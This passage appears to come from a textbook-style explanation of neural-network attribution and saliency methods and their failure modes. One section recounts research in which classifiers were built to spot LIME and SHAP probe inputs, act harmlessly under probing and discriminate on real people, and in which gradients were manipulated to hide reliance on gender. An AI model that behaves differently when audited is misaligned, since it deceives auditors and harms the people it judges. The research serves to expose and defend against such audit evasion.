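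In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention layer computes weighted averages whose weights depend on the input. Wang and colleagues say that S is the Jacobian for differentiable networks, but they also describe attention as a weighting matrix that depends on the input, and for attention these two descriptions give different matrices.

A simplified attention layer with two numbers as input shows the difference. Let the output be a × x1 + (1 − a) × x2, where a = exp(x1)/(exp(x1) + exp(x2)), so the larger number gets more weight. At (3, 1), a is 0.881 and the output is 2.762. The two matrices have one row each:

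| | x1 | x2 | Offset needed to give 2.762 | Predicted effect of raising x2 by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held fixed | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | +0.012 |
| Jacobian | 1.091 | −0.091 | −0.420 | −0.009 |

The output actually falls by 0.009 because raising x2 also shifts weight away from the larger number, an effect that the fixed-weight matrix omits. Both rows reproduce the output at (3, 1), so reproducing an output is no evidence that a matrix can predict the effect of a change.

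*Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) states that the two matrices agree exactly when the attention weights do not vary with the input. A derivation in *MSign* (2026) shows that the weights hardly respond to small changes when nearly all the weight is on one position, so the gap between the matrices may also be small in that case.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed the fixed-weight matrix for whole language models by holding constant the attention weights, the divisors that rescale each layer's values, and the nonlinear part of each activation function. This "detached Jacobian" reproduced the models' output vectors with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce them. The close match follows from the algebra, because each constant equals the value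 the model computed. It confirms that the calculation is correct but does not show what rule the models use.

The matrix is still informative about how a model assembled one output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", one Llama model predicted "most". The leading input patterns of the SVD corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output patterns to "most" and "one". But Golden notes that the matrix is valid only at the exact input and would be extremely different a short distance away. It cannot establish what the model would have predicted if the prompt had named another town.

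### How far the local map extends

Even in a ReLU network, the local map may hold only over a tiny distance. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all units, of

|z| / (length of the gradient of z),

where z is the unit's sum before the ReLU. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give this formula. For the two-unit network at (2, 0.5), the first unit gives 1.5/√2 = 1.06 and the second gives 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the boundary is 0.5 away.

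Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from a typical input to the nearest boundary in small networks trained to read handwritten digits. It stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, the distance would be between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about the same as changing one pixel by between half a grey level and two grey levels. Almost any perturbation that a person could see would cross many boundaries.

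But crossing a boundary switches only one unit, which may barely change A in a network with hundreds of units. The change was large in the two-unit example because there was only one other unit.

The boundaries are also unevenly spread after training. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how many times units switched along straight lines between pairs of examples in a small medical dataset. Training reduced the count between examples of the same class and increased it between examples of different classes. If this holds more widely, a local map is least reliable toward the other class, which is the direction an investigator needs to explore to learn how the network separates the two.

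### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. To investigate why, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added random noise to one photograph. The final image still looked the same to a person, and the network classified every version correctly, but its sensitivities to a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) calls this the shattered gradients problem, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements showing that it gets worse as networks get deeper.

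Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging out the fluctuations. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + noise) over the n copies.

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. With n copies, the random error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

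In the two-unit network at (2, 0.9), the ordinary gradient is (1, −1), but a boundary lies 0.1 away. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the copies cross it and have a sensitivity of 0 to x2, so the average gradient is (1, −0.84). With σ = 0.5, the average is (0.94, −0.52). Both averages describe the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood whose size the investigator sets through σ. Neither is a better estimate of the gradient at (2, 0.9), which is exactly (1, −1).

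*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at x is the average of f over the noisy copies of x. This holds only if the investigator keeps the signs of the sensitivities. Equal numbers of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1, which is not the gradient of any blurred version of f.

It is less clear whether the smoother map is more faithful to the network. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on 200 images, because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately describe what the network does, and called their own explanation a conjecture. The added noise also pushes a pixel that is already at maximum brightness out of range in half the copies, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such impossible values put new noise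 into almost every SmoothGrad map. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids random copies by replacing the hard on/off switches with gradual ones when computing the map.

Another option is to train the network differently. Bhusal and Alam (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, made the maps sparser and less sensitive to small changes in the input, but the maps could change even when the network's scores hardly did. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced this problem. Such training produces a different network, so its cleaner map does not explain the speckles in the original network's map.

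### Saturated outputs

A gradient can also be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. Consider f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, after which f stays at 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), yet setting both inputs to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. Setting only one of them to 0 has no effect, so replacing inputs one at a time also misses this dependence. SmoothGrad would help only if σ were large enough for some noisy copies of the input to cross the boundary x1 + x2 = 1, which is 0.71 away.

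Probabilities saturate too. If a classifier's log-odds for "cow" are 10, the probability is 0.99995, and a small increase in the log-odds raises the probability by only 0.000045 times as much. A saliency map of the probability would then be almost black, even if the log-odds depended strongly on the animal's pixels. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the score from before the conversion to probabilities, which avoids this saturation but not saturation inside the network. Integrated gradients, a method for dividing an output among the inputs, addresses both kinds of saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

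## Dividing an output among the inputs

A sensitivity is a rate of change, but people who ask which inputs mattered often want to know how much of the output came from each input. An attribution method assigns each input a share of the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a formula for the capital that two investments produce in ten years, 1.05 x1 + 10 x2. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000.

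The shares are obvious here because the formula is linear, but they are less obvious for f = min(1, x1 + x2), a shorter form of the saturated function from the end of the previous section. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero and removing either input alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0.

Dividing an output requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the difference to divide is 1. A method is complete if its shares always sum to the output minus the baseline output.

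### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each input by its sensitivity:

share of xi = xi × ∂f/∂xi.

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives shares measured from an implicit baseline of zero. In a ReLU network with the local linear map f = A x + b, the shares sum to A x, so they leave out the offset b. For example, f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 1) has the gradient (1, 0) at (2, 1.5), so the shares are 2 and 0. The output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline, so the shares overstate the change by 1 because they omit the offset of −1. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the output is 1, but both shares are zero because the gradient is zero.

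### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid dependence on the gradient at a single point by averaging it along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

share of xi = (xi − xi′) × the average of ∂f/∂xi along the line.

The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Take evenly spaced points on the line, usually between 20 and 300.
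3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the results.
4. Multiply each average sensitivity by the distance that input moved.

For min(1, x1 + x2), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reaches the flat region halfway. Each sensitivity is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each input gets a share of one half. In the two-unit network at (2, 1.5), the second unit switches on two-thirds of the way along. The sensitivity to x2 is −1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages −2/3. Multiplying this by 1.5, the value of x2, gives x2 a share of −1. The share of x1 is 2, and the two shares sum to the output of 1.

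The method is always complete, apart from numerical error. Over each tiny step along the line, multiplying each input's sensitivity by its movement and summing over the inputs gives the change in f. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the total difference in f between the line's two ends.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a network, the investigator starts at the baseline and restores the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values, then

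share of xi = the sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For min(1, x1 + x2), whichever input is restored first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets one half. In the two-unit network, restoring x1 first takes the output from 0 to 2 and then to 1, while restoring x2 first takes it from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. These shares sum to 1, as the integrated gradients did, but they divide the output differently.

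An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of inputs, or more than a million runs for 20 inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced faster approximations under the name SHAP. It also replaced the fixed baseline with an average, so v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

There are two ways to compute this average. If half the cow classifier's training pictures show a cow on grass and half show empty sand, a network that follows the cow rule gives a cow on grass a score of 1, which is 0.5 above its average. The interventional version fills in unknown features from randomly chosen pictures. Knowing only that there is grass leaves the expected score at 0.5, so the cow gets the whole 0.5 and the grass gets nothing. The conditional version uses only pictures that match the known features. Every picture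 with grass contains a cow, so knowing about the grass raises the expected score to 1, and each feature gets 0.25.

The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the network ignores. The interventional version is better for finding a network's rule, because it measures how much the network relies on each feature instead of measuring correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that defenders of the conditional version object to the interventional one because it tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

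### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of one input. For a photograph, the investigator

1. divides the image into regions;
2. makes many versions in which random regions are switched off, for example by replacing them with an average of nearby pixels;
3. runs the network on every version;
4. gives more weight to versions that resemble the original;
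5. chooses a constant c and slopes s1, s2, … that minimise the weighted sum of [ f(z) − c − s1 z1 − s2 z2 − … ]², where zi is 1 if region i is on and 0 if it is off.

The slopes are the attributions. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero slopes small.

For min(1, x1 + x2), the four on/off settings give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is 1/4 + z1/2 + z2/2. The slopes sum to 1, the correct difference, but the fit gives 1/4 at the baseline instead of 0 and 5/4 at the input instead of 1. It fails Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy condition, which requires the constant plus the shares to equal the network's output. With a third input, the best fit also gets the difference wrong. For min(1, x1 + x2 + x3), each slope is 1/4, so the slopes sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

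Lundberg and Lee showed that a different choice of weights turns the slopes into Shapley values. If k of the n parts are on, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. The weight is infinite when everything is on or everything is off, so the fit has to be exact at the input and the baseline. The slopes then become one half each with two inputs and one third each with three. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates these slopes from a sample of the settings.

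### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance Rj among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Ri = the sum over j of [ ai wij / (zj + ε) ] × Rj.

Here ai is the output of unit i, wij is the weight from i to j, zj is the total input to unit j, including its bias, and ε is a small number with the same sign as zj that prevents division by zero. In the two-unit network at (2, 0.5), only the first unit is on. It receives 2 from x1 and −0.5 from x2, so its relevance of 1.5 is divided between them in those amounts.

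Gradient times input gives the same values. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in ReLU networks, provided ε is negligible. LRP therefore gives zero to both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1). In the ReLU form of that function, the whole output at this point comes from a bias, so no relevance reaches the inputs.

Other LRP rules divide the output differently. One passes relevance back only through positive contributions. In the example at (2, 0.5), it assigns all 1.5 to x1 and hides the opposing effect of x2. The same rule can credit an input that has no effect. The network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) always equals ReLU(x2), but at (1, 1) the rule assigns half of the output to each input.

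### What the axioms settle

Empirical tests can't easily distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, so Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, properties a good method should have. Besides completeness, two axioms are especially relevant to finding a network's rule. An input that doesn't affect the function's output should get zero attribution, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. The positive-only LRP rule violates both in the last example.

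| Method | Complete? | Zero for ignored inputs? | Same for equivalent networks? | Shares for min(1, x1 + x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | in ReLU networks without biases | yes | yes | 0, 0 |
| Single removal | if there are no interactions | yes | yes | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | ½, ½ |
| LIME | not in general | not always | yes | ½, ½ with equal weights |
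| LRP, basic rule | in ReLU networks without biases | in ReLU networks | in ReLU networks | 0, 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass all three tests but can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input one half. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". Setting x2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the function relies on x2 even though integrated gradients give it no share. A zero share from integrated gradients is therefore not evidence that a network ignores an input.

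Completeness is also a limited guarantee, because it covers only the removal of every feature at once. The shares can be wrong about the effect of removing fewer features. For min(1, x1 + x2), each input gets a share of one half, but removing just one of them leaves the output unchanged. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the gradient-based and removal methods they studied can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent interactions.

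In a classifier of handwritten digits, deleting the pixels that had the largest effect when removed alone changed the score fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect. One suggested explanation is that several pixels in the middle of the digit were interchangeable, so deleting one changed the score little but deleting many changed it more.

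### Attributions as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do the same thing. Each fits a linear function to the network on some set of perturbed inputs, its neighbourhood, and minimises some measure of error, its loss. The loss compares either the outputs of the two functions or their gradients. For a baseline of zero, the choices are:

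| Method | Neighbourhood of x | The fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise of a chosen size | gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | x plus noise of a chosen size | outputs |
| Gradient times input | x scaled down very slightly | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | x scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | parts on or off, mostly close to x | outputs |
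| KernelSHAP | parts on or off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Single removal | one part at a time | outputs |

LRP is not on the list, though its basic rule is covered in ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input.

The account explains why the methods disagree about min(1, x1 + x2). The gradient of (0, 0) predicts the output perfectly for any change shorter than 0.71, the distance to the edge of the flat region, but wrongly predicts that removing both inputs would leave the output unchanged. Slopes of one half correctly predict the effect of removing both inputs but not the effect of small changes. Han and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear fit to the whole function. It is therefore futile to look for the best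 explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

Their experiments on life expectancy data support the account. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores to each other. LIME, KernelSHAP, single removal, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed a second group with similar scores. The second group was better at identifying unimportant features when the researchers tested the scores by setting features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did better when the test added random noise instead. This kind of test favours methods that use similar perturbations, so doing well on it does not show that a method is better in general.

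Han and colleagues recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous data because these methods recover the weights of a linear model. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. That is a fault if the goal is to recover the formula, but in the investment example these products are the shares the investor wanted.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on several kinds of data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. On a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly, as expected from the account of Han and colleagues. For 10 of the 15 pairs among the six methods, the feature rankings were negatively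 correlated for multiple defendants.

The pattern was less clear for a network that sorts news articles by topic. All the gradient-based methods ranked words fairly similarly, but most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels was 0.001.

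Two methods can also agree on which features matter but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit risk model, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

Checking whether such disagreements are errors requires correct answers to compare with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. Because they knew the equations, they could apply the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients to the true system as well as to the network. The sizes of the network's attribution scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the true values from the matching kind of formula, except under the positive-only LRP rule. With true values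 from a different kind of formula, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. In this case, the methods disagreed mostly because they measure different quantities.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that when explanations conflicted, people either fell back on arbitrary habits, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

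### What the baseline means

Even a single method gives different answers for different baselines. Take a network that follows the joint rule a × g, which requires both a cow and grass, and a picture of a cow on grass. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the following shares:

| Baseline | Cow | Grass | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, no cow | 0.5 | 0.5 | Why does the picture score higher than empty sand? |
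| Grass, no cow | 1 | 0 | Why does it score higher than an empty pasture? |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 1 | Why does it score higher than a cow on a beach? |

All three rows are correct. Grass gets no share in the second row because it is the same in both pictures, not because the network ignores it.

Higgs and colleagues describe a realistic case from a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the shares explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics dominated. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the shares explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.

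For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline, on which an object classifier's scores are close to zero. But a pixel that is already black has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its share is always zero. A map for a photograph of a black cow would therefore leave out the blackest parts of the animal, however much the network relied on them.

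The meaning of the zero baseline in gradient times input depends on how the data were prepared. Engineers often subtract each input's average before training. Zero then stands for the average value, and the shares explain how the output departs from what it would be if every input were average.

Averaging the shares over many baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it also changes which gap the shares explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that a single baseline explains the gap between two particular cases, while a range of baselines explains the gap from an expected output. Under the joint rule, averaging over all four kinds of picture gives the cow and the grass 0.375 each. These shares sum to 0.75, the amount by which the score for a cow on grass exceeds the average score of 0.25. The average hides the fact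 that either feature can account for the whole difference when the other is already present.

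## Perturbed inputs unlike the training data

Many of the probes described so far run the network on altered inputs, such as photographs with grey squares in them or sentences with words missing. These inputs are often off-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the training data. The network's output may then change because the input is strange, rather than because the network relied on what the investigator removed.

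### How a grey patch can mislead

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, but greying out only the background lowered it to 0.003. In a similar case from *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), replacing a bird with random pixel values lowered the probability of the bird label from 0.44 to 0.19, but replacing background pixels lowered it to 0.16.

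These classifiers may have relied on the scenery, as the wildlife classifier of Beery and colleagues probably did to some extent. But the replacement may also have misled them. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the network uses, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A replacement can spoof a network by making the input resemble a different one, or by creating a combination that never occurred in training. The fall in probability is the total of both effects.

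Inputs unlike the training data can also push the output consistently in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan. Across many scans, masking shifted the predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour stayed visible. An occlusion map of this classifier could therefore mark a patch as evidence of a tumour just because covering almost any patch makes "healthy" more likely.

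### Why training leaves these responses open

Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. A small change to a real input keeps it plausible only if the change moves it along the surface rather than off it. Training corrects the network's errors only at points on or near the surface.

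Suppose a network computes f = w1x1 + w2x2, and the two inputs are equal in every training example, like neighbouring pixels in a clear sky. The surface is the line x1 = x2. If the right answer is the inputs' common value, any weights that sum to 1 give the right answer on every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so both weights change by the same amount and w1 − w2 keeps its random starting value. The table shows two possible results.

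| Starting weights | Trained weights | Effect of raising both inputs by 1 | Effect of raising only x1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, −0.2 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| −0.3, 0.4 | 0.15, 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |

An investigator who changed x1 alone would correctly find that the first network relies on it much more than the second. But this difference comes entirely from the starting weights, and it never affects the output on data like the training data.

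Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, make the same argument about the layers inside a network. As they trained a network to classify small photographs, the Jacobian of the output with respect to each hidden layer increasingly aligned with the main directions in which that layer's activity varied. The alignment was far from complete, because it took many more directions to account for the Jacobian than for the activity. These measurements concern hidden layers, so they support the argument about grey patches on images only indirectly.

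Training can also suppress the leftover sensitivities. In the two-input example, a slight penalty on large weights would gradually shrink w1 − w2 and leave both weights near 0.5. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data too scarce or too discrete to trace out a surface, such as the examples in modular addition. If the Jacobian and offset at each training input have a limited total size, the error is lowest when every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of that input. Such a network would not respond to small steps at right angles to the input, and its saliency map for a training image would be a scaled copy of the image. Real networks only approach this ideal, and the theorem does not cover steps as large as those a grey patch makes.

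### More plausible replacements

Agarwal and Nguyen compared replacements by outlining the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filling the outline in four ways and running a classifier on the results.

| Bird replaced with | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| a blurred version of itself | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| background generated by another network | 8.9% |
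| random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring takes little compute but leaves a lot of information in the image. When the researchers blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the correct label was still 0.32. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it is also the least natural filling, so spoofing may account for some of the drop.

Infilling, in which a generative network draws plausible content, removed nearly as much information and produced realistic pictures. It took about 0.2 seconds per picture, so an occlusion map with 4,356 patch positions would need about 15 minutes. The generative network also makes errors. When the researchers kept the bird and had it generate a new background, it drew feathers and beaks there.

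Another option is to sample the replacement from real data. Interventional SHAP samples at random, which can produce combinations of values that never occur. Conditional SHAP avoids this by sampling only values that fit the rest of the input, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this requires a model of which values go together. The random pixel values in the bird example came from a simple model of this kind, and the results did not look like photographs.

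Even a perfect infilling model would not help with the cow classifier, because it would replace the grass behind a cow with more grass. The classifier's score would stay the same even if it relied on grass to recognize cows. A replacement that preserves every correlation in the training data cannot show which of the correlated features the network relies on.

Li and Janson measured how much of an effect comes from spoofing, although they replaced the values of components inside the language model GPT-2 instead of parts of its input. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component, they searched for the constant that harmed the predictions least. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so if another uninformative replacement does more harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing. For the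 median component, the least harmful constant did 11% as much harm as zero, 33% as much as the component's average value and 18% as much as its value on another prompt. Values from other prompts may have done more harm than the average because they carried information about the wrong names.

The least harmful constant did 89% as much harm as values from a version of the same prompt with different names. This suggests that carefully matched edits cause much less spoofing. But someone has to design these edits for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable edit.

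Some networks can leave out part of an input without replacing it. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, and Jain, Salman and colleagues argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that this makes removal more natural. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that vision transformers still classified correctly without some patches, but whose masked versions a convolutional network misclassified. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing data increased the bias of a decision-tree method on two medical datasets.

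Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to its outputs, so that the corrected outputs on masked inputs match the original outputs on intact ones. This takes little compute and reduced the bias on images, text and tables. But the correction is fitted to preserve the original answer whatever the mask covers, so it could also hide the effect of removing real evidence. The resulting explanation also describes the corrected model rather than the original.

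### Removing and retraining

Another way to make altered inputs familiar is to train on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, do this in a test of attribution methods called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, in both the training and the test images.
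3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better ranking.

Retraining experiments provide some of the best evidence for the off-distribution objection. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels lowered a photograph classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the useful information. The original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

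In ROAR, the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better. The test takes a lot of computation, since the researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

ROAR also measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not which features the original network relied on. Suppose a network follows the grass rule, and an attribution method correctly ranks grass first. If the investigator removes the grass from every picture and retrains, the new network learns to detect the cow and makes no errors. ROAR would then give the correct ranking a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can hide an effect. They recommend removing increasing shares of the pixels,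 since accuracy should fall once all the redundant features are gone.

A ranking can also score well without containing any information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed areas more like rectangles. It cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues observed that squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed areas may explain part of its success.

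### Models built to mislead explanations

If behaviour on real inputs does not determine behaviour on probe inputs, someone can choose the two separately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine an organisation that wants to hide a discriminatory classifier from an auditor. They built one as follows:

1. Start with a biased rule, such as one that labels every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
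2. Perturb real records in the way that LIME or SHAP does, and train a detector to tell the perturbed records from the real ones.
3. Apply the biased rule to records that the detector classes as real, and a harmless rule to the others.

The model makes biased decisions about real people, but LIME and SHAP compute their scores mostly from its harmless decisions about perturbed records. The perturbed records are easy to detect. The version of LIME that the researchers imitated adds random noise to every feature, so a yes-or-no entry coded as 0 or 1 might become 0.37.

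The table shows how often the attack stopped the sensitive feature from ranking as the most important. The sensitive feature was race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. The harmless rule used a single feature in each case.

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased rule on real records, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 91% |
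| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers designed to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real record the researchers tested. Those designed to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as perturbed, so they applied the biased rule less consistently. When the detector could not distinguish real records from perturbed ones, the attack failed and both methods ranked race first. Plausible perturbations therefore also protect against the attack. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) found SHAP easier to protect than LIME because SHAP's perturbed records are more realistic.

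Gradients involve only vanishingly small changes, but someone can manipulate them too. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income.

The gradient shows that gender dominates. Suppose everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, and the bank changes the formula to

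0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × tax.

For every real applicant, 1000 × tax equals 400 × income, so the score is unchanged. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender seems negligible.

Anders and colleagues prove that a similar change is possible for any classifier whose data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. They also trained image classifiers whose attribution maps resembled the number 42, whatever the image showed. The classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

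They fix this by keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface. Both loan formulas then give (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which ranks gender first again. For images, the investigator has to estimate the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a dataset of small photographs.

The results show that an explanation based on implausible inputs cannot prove that a model is fair. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces models that conceal their rules, because the researchers built all these models to do so.

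### When the response to a strange input matters

Many networks will receive inputs unlike their training data when in use. Mud on a camera lens hides part of a scene much as a grey patch does, and hospital records often lack test results. If a tumour classifier outputs "healthy" whenever part of a scan is blank, its users need to know, and infilling the blank area before the test would hide the fault. Pasting an odd-looking object into a road scene can also be a relevant test, because a self-driving car can meet odd objects on the road.

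Some questions also can't be answered without off-distribution inputs. Only a picture unlike this network's training pictures, such as a cow on sand, can distinguish the cow rule from the grass rule. Such a picture is still an ordinary photograph that the network could easily receive.

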